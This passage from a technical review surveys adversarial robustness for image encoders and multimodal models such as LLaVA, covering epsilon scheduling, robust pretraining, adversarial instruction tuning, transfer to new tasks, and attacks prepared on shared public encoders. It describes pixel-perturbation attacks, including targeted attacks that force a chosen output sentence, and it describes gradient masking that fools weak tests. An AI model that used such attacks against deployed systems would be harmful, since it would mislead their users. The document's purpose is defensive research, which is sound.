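Starting adversarial fine-tuning with weaker attacks makes a great difference for classifiers. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of six ordinary models on five datasets. Four models had been trained on labelled images, and two were CLIP encoders. The datasets covered aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and, in Caltech-256, a mix of objects.

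The first experiments used a fixed perturbation budget during training, as most research does. Even with a budget of 1/255, clean accuracy could be 14 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10 points, and some models learned almost nothing.

The later a model began to learn its task, the worse it was at the end of fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch (one pass through the training data). With attacks at 4/255, accuracy took about 10 of the 50 epochs to exceed 5% on Caltech-256, about 25 on Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues think strong attacks distort the pretrained model's useful features before it has learned the new task, leaving too little time to recover. This resembles the early loss of clean accuracy that led to LORE.

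Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and then gradually increases the budget:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < T_1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1}\,\varepsilon_{\text{goal}} & \text{if } T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[4pt] \varepsilon_{\text{goal}} & \text{if } t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Here t is the epoch and ε_goal is the budget the model should finally withstand. Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a goal of 4/255, the model trains on clean images for about the first quarter of training, on attacks of 1.6/255 at epoch 22, and on attacks of the full 4/255 from epoch 37.

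The schedule made a large difference for a CLIP vision transformer trained on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models where random guessing would get about 0.5% right. With a fixed budget of 4/255, the finished classifier scored 4.9% on clean images and 3.0% under attack. With the schedule, the same encoder scored 86.7% and 58.6%. Both runs used the same number of epochs, learning rate and final budget.

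The next table shows the results at 4/255, averaged over the five datasets. ViT and Swin are transformers, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design than ResNet-50.

| Starting model | Fixed budget, clean | Schedule, clean | Fixed budget, attacked | Schedule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.3% | 71.0% | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| Swin | 56.4% | 79.8% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1% | 84.1% | 37.6% | 45.7% |
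| ResNet-50 | 37.3% | 67.8% | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7% | 73.8% | 5.7% | 39.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1% | 80.7% | 14.4% | 49.1% |

The two CLIP encoders did worst with a fixed budget and gained the most from the schedule, which is encouraging for multimodal models. Their poor results with a fixed budget may help explain why Hua and colleagues, who trained at a fixed 8/255, found CLIP to be a poor starting point.

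The schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but at 4/255 it lowered robust accuracy in nine of them, none of which involved a CLIP encoder. For instance, the ordinary ViT's clean accuracy on Dogs rose from 56.4% to 70.7%, while its robust accuracy fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. At 8/255, where training with a fixed budget mostly fails, the schedule raised robust accuracy in almost every case.

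Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the schedule is still the better choice in cases like the ViT on Dogs, because it raised the model's expected robustness from 36.9% to 41.6%. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all attack sizes from zero to the goal. This is a sensible measure if many images are clean or only slightly altered. But an attacker who can use the whole budget has no reason to use less, and the ViT trained at a fixed budget is safer against that attacker.

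The gradual increase matters more than the clean start. The table shows Swin's results on Cars under different schedules, all with a target of 4/255.

| Schedule | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget throughout | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Clean images until epoch 12, then the full budget at once | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Steady increase over all 50 epochs | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Clean until epoch 12, full budget by epoch 37 (the default) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
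| Clean until epoch 5, full budget by epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |

Switching suddenly from clean images to full-strength attacks destroyed what the model had learned, and it never recovered. The last row also suggests that the default isn't the best choice for robustness.

These scores come from a fairly weak ten-step APGD attack. Ngnawé and colleagues checked Swin on Cars and Aircraft with AutoAttack, and the accuracy of the scheduled models fell by only about one point. They don't report the same check for the CLIP encoders, where the improvement was largest.

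### Whether a robust start still helps

Epsilon-Scheduling shows that a robust starting model isn't strictly necessary, but one can still be useful. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table compares accuracy under attack at 4/255, using the schedule for ordinary and CLIP models and a fixed budget for robust models, since the fixed budget generally gave robust models better robust accuracy than the schedule did.

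| Design | Aircraft, ordinary start | Aircraft, CLIP start | Aircraft, robust start | Cars, ordinary start | Cars, CLIP start | Cars, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 13.2% | 33.9% | 43.3% | 19.1% | 58.6% | 49.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 38.0% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 74.1% | 68.4% |
| Swin | 32.0% | – | 56.5% | 43.2% | – | 60.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1% | – | 41.8% | 19.3% | – | 45.8% |

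Among models pretrained on ImageNet, those with robust pretraining always ended up more robust than ordinary ones, often by more than 20 points. The schedule closed most of the gap in clean accuracy but much less of the gap in robustness. On Cars, however, ordinary CLIP encoders ended up more robust than adversarially pretrained ImageNet models of the same general design, probably because CLIP had learned more about cars from its web data than the other models could from ImageNet. On Aircraft and Caltech-256 the adversarially pretrained models were still more robust, so broad pretraining can make up for a lack of initial robustness, but not reliably.

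The experiment also has a narrower goal than FARE or ΔCLIP. After fine-tuning on Cars, the model is a car classifier, and Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test whether it could still recognise other things. LLaVA needs an encoder that remains useful for almost any image.

### Schedules for multimodal models

No published study appears to have tried Epsilon-Scheduling, or any similar increase in pixel budget from zero, on a full multimodal model that starts with an ordinary encoder. Recent encoder-only methods don't increase the budget from zero either. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues gradually increase the learning rate at the start of DAFT's training, but train against attacks at 4/255. ΔCLIP's pretraining increases the budget between stages, but from 4/255 to 8/255.

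The closest work orders training examples by difficulty in other ways. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) trains vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, to withstand disturbances such as misleading text added to the instruction. Models trained on the disturbances in order of difficulty became more robust, and trained more stably, than models trained on them in random order. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found, in experiments with the open model Qwen2.5-VL, that selecting adversarial examples that are too hard can harm training. *RobustVLA* (2025) does train vision-language-action models on small pixel perturbations. It recommends keeping the perturbations small because they already gave strong robustness to larger noise, but noise is easier to resist than a deliberate attack of the same size.

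These results make it worth trying to strengthen the attack gradually while fine-tuning LLaVA, though the encoder would probably have to be trained too. With a frozen CLIP encoder, a gradual increase would only delay the point at which the features become useless to the language model. The failed attempts therefore leave open whether unfreezing the encoder and slowly strengthening the attack could make an ordinary LLaVA robust.

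### Adversarial instruction tuning on a robust encoder

Developers can also combine the two routes by starting with an adversarially pretrained encoder and then training the whole LLaVA on attacked images. Wang and colleagues' ΔLLaVA combines ΔCLIP with ordinary instruction tuning, while their Δ²LLaVA combines it with adversarial instruction tuning. They trained one Δ²LLaVA with three-step attacks at 4/255 and another with five-step attacks at 8/255. In the table, COCO scores are CIDEr and the others are percentages. VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs.

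| Test | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA (4/255) | Δ²LLaVA (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 120.1 | 116.6 | 108.6 |
| COCO, attacked at 4/255 | 100.1 | 104.4 | 95.4 |
| COCO, attacked at 8/255 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| VQAv2, clean | 74.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | 59.6 | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| VQAv2, attacked at 8/255 | 41.1 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| TextVQA, clean | 42.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
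| TextVQA, attacked at 8/255 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

Training at 4/255 seems worthwhile, since it improved every score under attack and lowered scores on clean images by at most 3.5 points. Training at 8/255 is harder to recommend for general use. It raised the VQAv2 score by 11 points under the stronger attack, but lowered the clean COCO score by 11.5 points and even made captions worse under attacks at 4/255.

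The stronger training has a clearer advantage against attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence. At 16/255, such attacks succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts (20%) against the model trained at 4/255 and in 2 of 60 (3.3%) against the one trained at 8/255, though these samples are small.

Malik and colleagues found smaller gains from adversarial instruction tuning with AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, the model scored 43.5 on captioning and 30.2% on question answering, compared with 41.6 and 25.9% after ordinary instruction tuning. Question answering may have improved more because much of the instruction data consists of questions and answers. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, adversarial tuning brought no gain on either task.

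On clean images, the reported scores fell by 4.0 points in captioning and 2.4 in question answering. The captioning loss may be larger, because the two dataset scores that Malik and colleagues list, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8 rather than the 92.1 they report. That would make the loss about seven points, several times the gain under attack.

Adversarial instruction tuning therefore gives a modest gain on top of a robust encoder. Replacing ordinary CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L raised the captioning score under the ensemble attack from 1.1 to 41.6, about twenty times the further gain from Align+AT. A developer who can use only one of the two would do better to choose the encoder.

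### Freezing or updating the encoder

During adversarial instruction tuning, Wang and colleagues let the encoder keep learning at a low rate, while Malik and colleagues freeze it by default because updating it made their model less robust. Under the ensemble attack, updating the encoder lowered the captioning score from 43.5 to 35.1 and question answering from 30.2% to 28.3%. Captioning was then less robust than in Align, which had no adversarial instruction tuning.

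These findings don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues compared Δ²LLaVA only with ΔLLaVA, so their gains show that adversarial instruction tuning with a slowly changing encoder is better than ordinary instruction tuning. They didn't test a frozen encoder, which might have done even better. The learning rate could also matter a great deal, because if Malik and colleagues updated the encoder at the full rate, it would have moved much further from its pretrained weights than ΔCLIP did.

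The updated encoder falls further behind the frozen one as the test attacks get stronger. In captioning, the gap was 1.7 points under a single APGD run at 4/255, 6.0 points at 8/255, and 8.4 points under the ensemble attack. This may be because the encoder adapts to the three-step attacks used in instruction tuning and loses some of its resistance to stronger ones. Malik and colleagues argue more generally that developers should preserve the features learned in adversarial pretraining. On the present evidence, freezing a robust encoder is the safer default. A developer who wants to update it should include strong attacks in the tests, since a quick APGD run at 4/255 would reveal little of the damage.

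## Whether a base model's robustness survives adaptation to new tasks

Developers usually adapt a base model with ordinary data, so a robust encoder is worth building only if its robustness survives training without attacked images. Whether it survives depends mostly on which weights change. When a developer freezes the encoder and trains only what comes after it, much of the robustness tends to carry over, as long as the new images aren't too unlike the encoder's training data. Most of the robustness can disappear if the developer also trains the encoder. The clearest measurements come from small image classifiers, and there is less evidence for multimodal models.

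### What a frozen encoder guarantees

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear probing, the simplest kind of adaptation. The developer freezes an encoder g and trains a single linear layer W on its features. The output f(x) = Wg(x) is a list with one score per class, and the model picks the class with the highest score. CLIP's zero-shot classification has the same form. The rows of W are then the features of the class captions, scaled to length one.

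Their first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the loss on a new task. For a random sample of n images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1 \, S(W) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here 𝓛 is the average loss on clean images and 𝓛_adv is the average loss under the worst permitted attack. The sum is the average, over the sample, of the furthest an attack can move each image's features, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score. C₁ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the model's scores, and S(W) measures the size of the linear layer's weights. For the usual classification loss, C₁ is 2 and S(W) is the length of the longest row of W. The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as n grows,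 and C₂ is the largest possible loss.

An attack can therefore raise the loss a lot only if it moves the features far or the linear layer's weights are large enough to magnify small movements. Developers can limit the size of the weights even when they can't change the encoder. In one experiment, a penalty on large weights reduced the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46.

The second theorem is about a single image. If the model assigns image x to class y, a perturbation δ can't change the answer as long as

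$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

Suppose the score for "dog" is 3 higher than the score for "cat", and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1.5. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2, so an attack that moves the features by less than 2 can't raise the "cat" score above the "dog" score. A shift of 1.9, for example, can close at most 1.9 × 1.5 = 2.85 of the 3-point gap. If the same holds for every other class, no shift smaller than 2 can change the model's answer.

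The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a larger shift changes the answer only if it points in a harmful direction. In a test with images from CIFAR-10, a classifier withstood attacks on 42.2% of the images, but only 13.4% met the condition. The bound on the loss was even looser, allowing a rise of about 8.6 in the same test when the measured rise was 0.74. Nern and colleagues also had to estimate the largest feature shift with a 20-step PGD attack, which can miss a worse perturbation, so even the images that met the condition have no strict guarantee.

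Neither theorem covers LLaVA, which has a language model on top of its encoder instead of a linear layer. The basic reasoning still applies, since a language model that receives nearly the same features will usually write nearly the same answer. But nobody has a useful bound on how much a small change in the input can change a language model's output.

### Transfer to unfamiliar images

Robustness transferred unevenly in experiments by Nern and colleagues. They took a classifier that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet, froze its encoder and trained a new linear layer on clean images for each of three tasks. The attacks had a budget of 1/255.

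| New task | Sensitivity score | Rise in loss under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (natural and urban scenes) | 2.75 | 0.14 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images of everyday things) | 15.7 | 4.14 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 9.4 | 87% | 0% |

The failures can be detected from the sensitivity score, which was only 1.27 on ImageNet itself, but not from clean accuracy, which was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 than on Intel Image.

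Part of the problem on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST was how the images were prepared. They are only 32 and 28 pixels wide, respectively, and enlarging them to the encoder's 256 pixels produces blocks of constant colour unlike anything in a normal photograph. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. A developer could easily make a mistake like this without noticing.

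Smaller changes to the images do less damage. The researchers tested a different encoder, adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, on increasingly blurred versions of that dataset. At the heaviest blur, robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5% and clean accuracy from 67.3% to 63.9%.

This is a reason to prefer encoders with web-scale adversarial pretraining, because their training covers more kinds of image. Such pretraining isn't a complete solution, since even ΔCLIP failed on satellite images under attack.

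### What ordinary fine-tuning removes

Linear probing often gives poor clean accuracy, so developers have good reason to fine-tune the encoder as well. Nern and colleagues tested how this affects robustness, again training only on clean images. The table shows their results for the CIFAR-100 encoder under attacks at 8/255.

| New task | Frozen encoder, clean | Frozen encoder, attacked | Full fine-tuning, clean | Full fine-tuning, attacked |
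|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 56.2% | 95.1% | 40.0% |
| Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 90.1% | 7.5% |

Full fine-tuning almost eliminated robustness on two of the three tasks. On CIFAR-10 the sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93, so the encoder itself had become fragile. This is expected, because the ordinary training loss rewards any feature that helps on clean images, including features that a small perturbation can reverse. A developer who measured only clean accuracy would see it rise by 11 to 23 points and miss the loss of robustness.

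The ImageNet encoder gave the opposite result. Under attacks at 1/255, full fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and made almost no difference on Intel Image. The frozen encoder had little robustness on the enlarged images to lose, and fine-tuning probably helped by adapting the features to them. Training the linear layer first and then the whole model worked better, reaching 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on Fashion-MNIST. But the same method left the CIFAR-100 encoder with only 1.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

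The scores suggest that freezing is worthwhile mainly when the encoder is already stable on the new images. They don't show that the ImageNet encoder tolerates fine-tuning better, because the attacks on it had an eighth of the budget used on the CIFAR-100 encoder. Nern and colleagues think a high sensitivity score may indicate when fine-tuning would preserve more robustness than freezing, although they call this only a first indication.

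Encoders without adversarial training provide some indirect evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven such encoders trained without labels with one trained on labels. Most of the seven were somewhat more robust than the one trained on labels. With a linear layer on a frozen encoder, the best of the seven, MoCoV3, averaged 80.5% accuracy on clean images from new datasets and 40.3% under attack, compared with 74.6% and 31.2% for the encoder trained on labels. Fine-tuning the whole model narrowed this gap considerably.

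The advantage also mostly disappeared in segmentation (labelling every pixel) and object detection, even when the encoders stayed frozen. In segmentation, attacks cut the label-free encoders' scores by 73–76% and the other encoder's by 78%. Çağatan and colleagues suggest the extra components these tasks need may override the encoder's robustness. That would be worrying for LLaVA, because its language model is far larger than its encoder.

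### Multimodal models

LLaVA's results are more reassuring than this comparison suggests. Ordinary instruction tuning also adapts a model with clean data. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way with a frozen AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, and it kept most of its captioning score under moderate attacks.

In OpenFlamingo, the encoder also beat both ordinary CLIP and FARE on every task, as measured by the average of clean performance and performance under the ensemble attack at 8/255. Robustness from adversarial pretraining survives better when the encoder is paired with a large language model than the label-free encoders' robustness did in the segmentation tests, possibly because those encoders had only a small, accidental advantage to lose.

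It is much less clear whether a robust encoder stays robust when developers unfreeze it during instruction tuning on clean data, as some do with standard encoders in newer models. Direct measurements seem to be scarce. In the closest result, updating the encoder made LLaVA less robust even during adversarial instruction tuning. Tuning on clean data would probably do more damage, since nothing in the data would counteract the loss, though a low learning rate might limit it.

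Testing this would take fairly little compute. Someone could take a LLaVA with ΔCLIP or AdvXLCLIP-L, continue training it on clean data with the encoder unfrozen, and measure robust accuracy at intervals. Until then, developers who update a robust encoder shouldn't assume that its published robustness scores still apply. They could include attacked images in the training, but this adversarial training would take additional compute.

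### Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

Some models can adapt without changing their weights. With in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model infers the task from them. Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that robustness can carry over in this setting, for a simplified model and a simple family of tasks.

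Each task is to sort points into two classes. The points in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the tasks differ by a random rotation, so a direction that separates the classes in one task is useless in another. The model sees N clean, labelled points and then has to classify a new point that an attacker has moved by a limited distance. It is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the design behind language models. If it has enough layers and trains on attacked points from T tasks, its error under attack on a new task satisfies

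$$\text{robust error} - \text{lowest possible robust error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor and with high probability". The gap approaches zero as both T and N grow. No classifier could do better under attack, even one designed with full knowledge of the task. The same transformer trained on clean points generally can't reach this optimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

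A small example shows why. Suppose one feature averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a variance of 1. A second feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of only 0.01. On clean data the two are equally informative, since each averages one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier gives feature i a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where μᵢ is the feature's average in the positive class, λᵢ is its variance and τ depends on the attack. Without an attack τ is zero, and it grows with the distance the attacker can move a point. At a distance of about 0.35, τ is 0.5 and the two classifiers compare as follows:

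| Classifier | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean points | 1.00 | 10.00 | 8% | 85% |
| Best for attacked points | 0.67 | 0.20 | 15% | 25% |

The clean classifier relies heavily on the second feature, which the attacker can easily reverse. The robust classifier gives that feature little weight, so it loses some information that is useful on clean points. Kumano proves that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy in this way whenever the informative features differ in variance, and that more data can't prevent it. In simulations with 100 features and 1,000 examples per task, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0% and raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 77.6%.

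Robust adaptation can also require more examples. In one version of the problem with d features, a single example is enough to get close to the best clean accuracy, but getting equally close to the best robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to √d. Going from 100 features to 10,000 would therefore require about ten times as many examples for robust accuracy.

This setting is very different from that of a deployed model. The new tasks differ from the training tasks only by a rotation, and the attacker can change the new point but not the examples in the prompt. The proof also doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because the weights never change.

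Kumano tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on photographs. The transformers had to tell apart pairs of classes that hadn't appeared in training, given 50 examples of each class. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. However, the transformers received a 512-number summary of each photograph, and the attacker changed those numbers rather than the pixels.

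The adversarial models in these photograph tests also started from the weights of the ordinary ones, so by the usual definition they were adversarially fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. The results are good evidence for adversarial training across many tasks, but they don't show that it has to begin at the start of pretraining.

### Predicting which encoders will transfer

Training a LLaVA around each candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so a less demanding test beforehand would be useful. The sensitivity score needs only unlabelled images, and a developer can compare an encoder's score on the new images with its score on its training data. The score is less suitable for comparing different encoders, because multiplying all of an encoder's features by ten would make its score ten times worse without making it easier to fool. An encoder that gave every image the same features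 would also get a perfect score of zero.

Malik and colleagues designed a test that avoids both problems by checking whether an encoder's features can stand in for CLIP's. They freeze the robust encoder φ_r and CLIP's encoder φ_c, then train a single linear layer W to convert one set of features into the other:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\, W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

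where B is the number of images in a batch. After six passes through the training data, they use the converted features for zero-shot classification with CLIP's captions and attack the images with ten-step PGD at 1/255. To do well, an encoder needs features that are stable under attack and also contain the information in CLIP's features.

The two AdvXL encoders, which were adversarially pretrained on captioned web images, did well across the benchmarks. Four encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. Malik and colleagues tested just one of those four, ViT-B/16, in LLaVA, and it was much less robust there than either AdvXL encoder.

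Three encoders are too few to show that the test can do more than separate strong candidates from weak ones. The published comparison also leaves out the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which later did best in LLaVA, so it doesn't show whether the test would have led a developer to choose them. The test might well have missed their main advantage, since the AdvXL encoders passed it even though LLaVA is much worse at reading text with them than with the AdvXLCLIP encoders. A developer who cares about reading text would need to add a test for it.

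### Attacks prepared on a shared encoder

Sharing a base model also helps attackers, because images prepared on a public encoder may work against every product built on it. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured this risk with 352 classifiers built from 21 public encoders in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. In about 20,000 comparisons, they attacked one classifier with images prepared on another built from the same encoder. They also tried attacks prepared on the encoder alone, without knowledge of the classifier's task or training.

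Attacks that used only the encoder were often nearly as effective as white-box attacks on the finished classifier. They also beat attacks that queried the classifier, but this comparison is weak because the querying attacker could make only ten attempts per image. Arakelyan and colleagues note that such attacks normally need at least a thousand.

Classifiers with only their final layers trained were much more vulnerable to adversarial images prepared on related classifiers than those with every weight fine-tuned. Developers therefore face a trade-off. Freezing a robust encoder preserves its robustness but keeps the product similar to a model that attackers can study. Fine-tuning every weight makes attacks prepared on related models less reliable, but it can leave the product vulnerable to direct attacks.

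Freezing still looks like the better choice for a robust encoder. These experiments used ordinary encoders, whose features are easy to change. Adversarial training makes a robust encoder's features harder to change, so fewer attacks prepared on it should succeed. Those that do succeed could still affect every product that shares the encoder.

Fine-tuning does not reliably protect against such attacks. Arakelyan and colleagues report that attacks prepared using only the encoder remained highly effective regardless of how the classifier had been trained. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes this persistence and looks for defences that developers can add without any control over pretraining. Developers who build on a public encoder should therefore judge that encoder by its white-box robustness.

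## How far fine-tuned robustness carries over to new attacks

A robustness score applies to one kind of attack at one perturbation budget, but attackers can use others. Adversarially fine-tuned encoders keep some of their robustness when an attacker searches more thoroughly or makes somewhat larger changes, but usually less than encoders with web-scale adversarial pretraining keep. Fine-tuned encoders have almost no protection against patch attacks, which change a small area of the image by any amount. Robustness to new attacks is a separate problem from robustness on new datasets, where the images change but the attack stays the same.

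### More thorough attacks at the same budget

A more thorough attack at the same budget should lower a well-defended model's accuracy only slightly.

*TGA-ZSR*, a fine-tuning method for CLIP, fails this test. It uses the text features of the correct class name to estimate which areas of an image matter, and trains the encoder to attend to the same areas as ordinary CLIP. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* compares it with other methods under three attacks at 1/255. One of them, CW (Carlini and Wagner), tries to reduce the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

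| Method | PGD, 10 steps | CW, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 3.06% | 3.94% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 21.92% | 23.35% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 33.77% | 33.04% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 35.85% | 34.87% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.93% | 38.24% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 39.15% | 38.30% | 37.74% |

TGA-ZSR had the second-highest average accuracy under PGD and was the best method on five of the 14 datasets, but under AutoAttack it was no better than ordinary CLIP. On pictures of pets, for example, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 0.06%.

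A defence can produce this pattern by making harmful perturbations hard to find without removing them. PGD looks only at the slope of the loss at the current point, so a defence that makes the slope misleading will stop it. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value by δ, and the defence adds a fine ripple to the loss:

$$\tilde{L}(\delta) = L(\delta) + 0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,\delta)$$

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.001, so the worst perturbation does almost as much damage as before. But the ripple's slope varies between −10 and 10. If the slope of L itself is about 1, the ripple determines the direction of most PGD steps, and the attack doesn't steadily increase the loss. An attack that tries different step sizes, or one that samples points without using slopes, can still find damaging perturbations.

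It isn't clear whether TGA-ZSR has this flaw. A common cause of such failures is a classification loss that goes flat when the model is very confident, but TGA-ZSR did well against CW, which doesn't depend on that loss. AutoAttack may have been more effective because it runs longer than PGD and CW, which both stopped after ten steps, or because it also searches without gradients. Training on weak two-step attacks can't be the whole explanation, because the other methods also trained on two-step attacks and lost less than two points between PGD and AutoAttack.

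TGA-ZSR's collapse is therefore evidence against one method, not against fine-tuning in general, but it is also a good reason to distrust any new defence tested only with short PGD runs. A prompt-based defence for LLaVA also looked less effective in a later test. Earlier research found that warning the model about a possible attack made it more robust under a single APGD run, but when Malik and colleagues repeated the test with APGD-Ensemble, the warnings brought only marginal gains to a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

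### Single attacks and ensembles in LLaVA

A more thorough attack separates the encoders much more clearly in LLaVA than in classification. The next table is based on Malik and colleagues' results at 8/255. The last two columns show how much of each model's score under a single APGD run remained under the ensemble.

| Encoder | Data for adversarial training | Captioning, single APGD | Captioning, ensemble | Captioning, share kept | Questions, share kept |
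|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-L | ImageNet | 38.98 | 13.03 | 33% | 55% |
| Sim-CLIP-L | ImageNet | 30.26 | 11.18 | 37% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36% | 53% |
| AdvXL-H | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 54.72 | 32.93 | 60% | 83% |
| AdvXL-G | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 56.25 | 34.39 | 61% | 81% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Captioned web images | 64.10 | 41.57 | 65% | 80% |

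A stronger attack should lower every model's score, but FARE lost two thirds of its captioning score while AdvXLCLIP-L lost about a third. FARE was still more robust than ordinary CLIP, which scored only 1.1 under the same attack.

The share of its robustness that an encoder keeps under new attacks depends more on the training data than on when adversarial training began. ViT-B/16, the encoder adversarially trained from the start on ImageNet alone, kept about as little as the two fine-tuned encoders, though its small size may be part of the reason. All three encoders trained on web images kept much more.

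A quick test is most misleading at large budgets. Malik and colleagues trained a second set of LLaVA models, this time updating the whole language model, and attacked them at three budgets. Averaged over two captioning datasets and TextVQA, the shares kept under the ensemble were:

| Encoder | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 77% | 56% | 40% |
| AdvXL-G | 87% | 81% | 62% |

A single APGD run gives an acceptable estimate of either encoder's robustness at 2/255, but at 8/255 it makes FARE look two and a half times as robust as the ensemble does.

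Developers don't seem to need attacks as thorough in training as in testing. When the same researchers applied adversarial instruction tuning to a LLaVA with the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, they tried one-, three- and five-step attacks. The captioning scores under the attack ensemble were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7 respectively, so even the model trained on one-step attacks held up well against a far stronger test. This only shows that weak training attacks are enough when the encoder is already robust.

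### Larger budgets

Adversarial training at one budget gives a model no direct reason to resist larger changes, and robustness falls quickly beyond the training budget. The methods in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* all trained at 1/255. This is how they did under AutoAttack at that budget and at two larger ones, again averaged over 14 datasets:

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
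| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

Doubling the perturbation budget roughly halved each model's accuracy, and doubling it again removed most of the remainder. The paper's main figures at 4/255 are higher, about 4–6%, because they average the results of AutoAttack and two weaker attacks. Regularisation improved AdvFLYP's accuracy by almost three points at the training budget but made no meaningful difference at 4/255.

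A developer who expects larger attacks can train at a larger perturbation budget, but this lowers clean accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on nine datasets, raising the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced clean accuracy by 7–8 points for both FARE and TeCoA. Accuracy under attacks at 4/255 rose by 10.6 points for FARE and 3.5 for TeCoA. FARE therefore depends more on having the right training budget, and it gains more robustness for the clean accuracy it loses.

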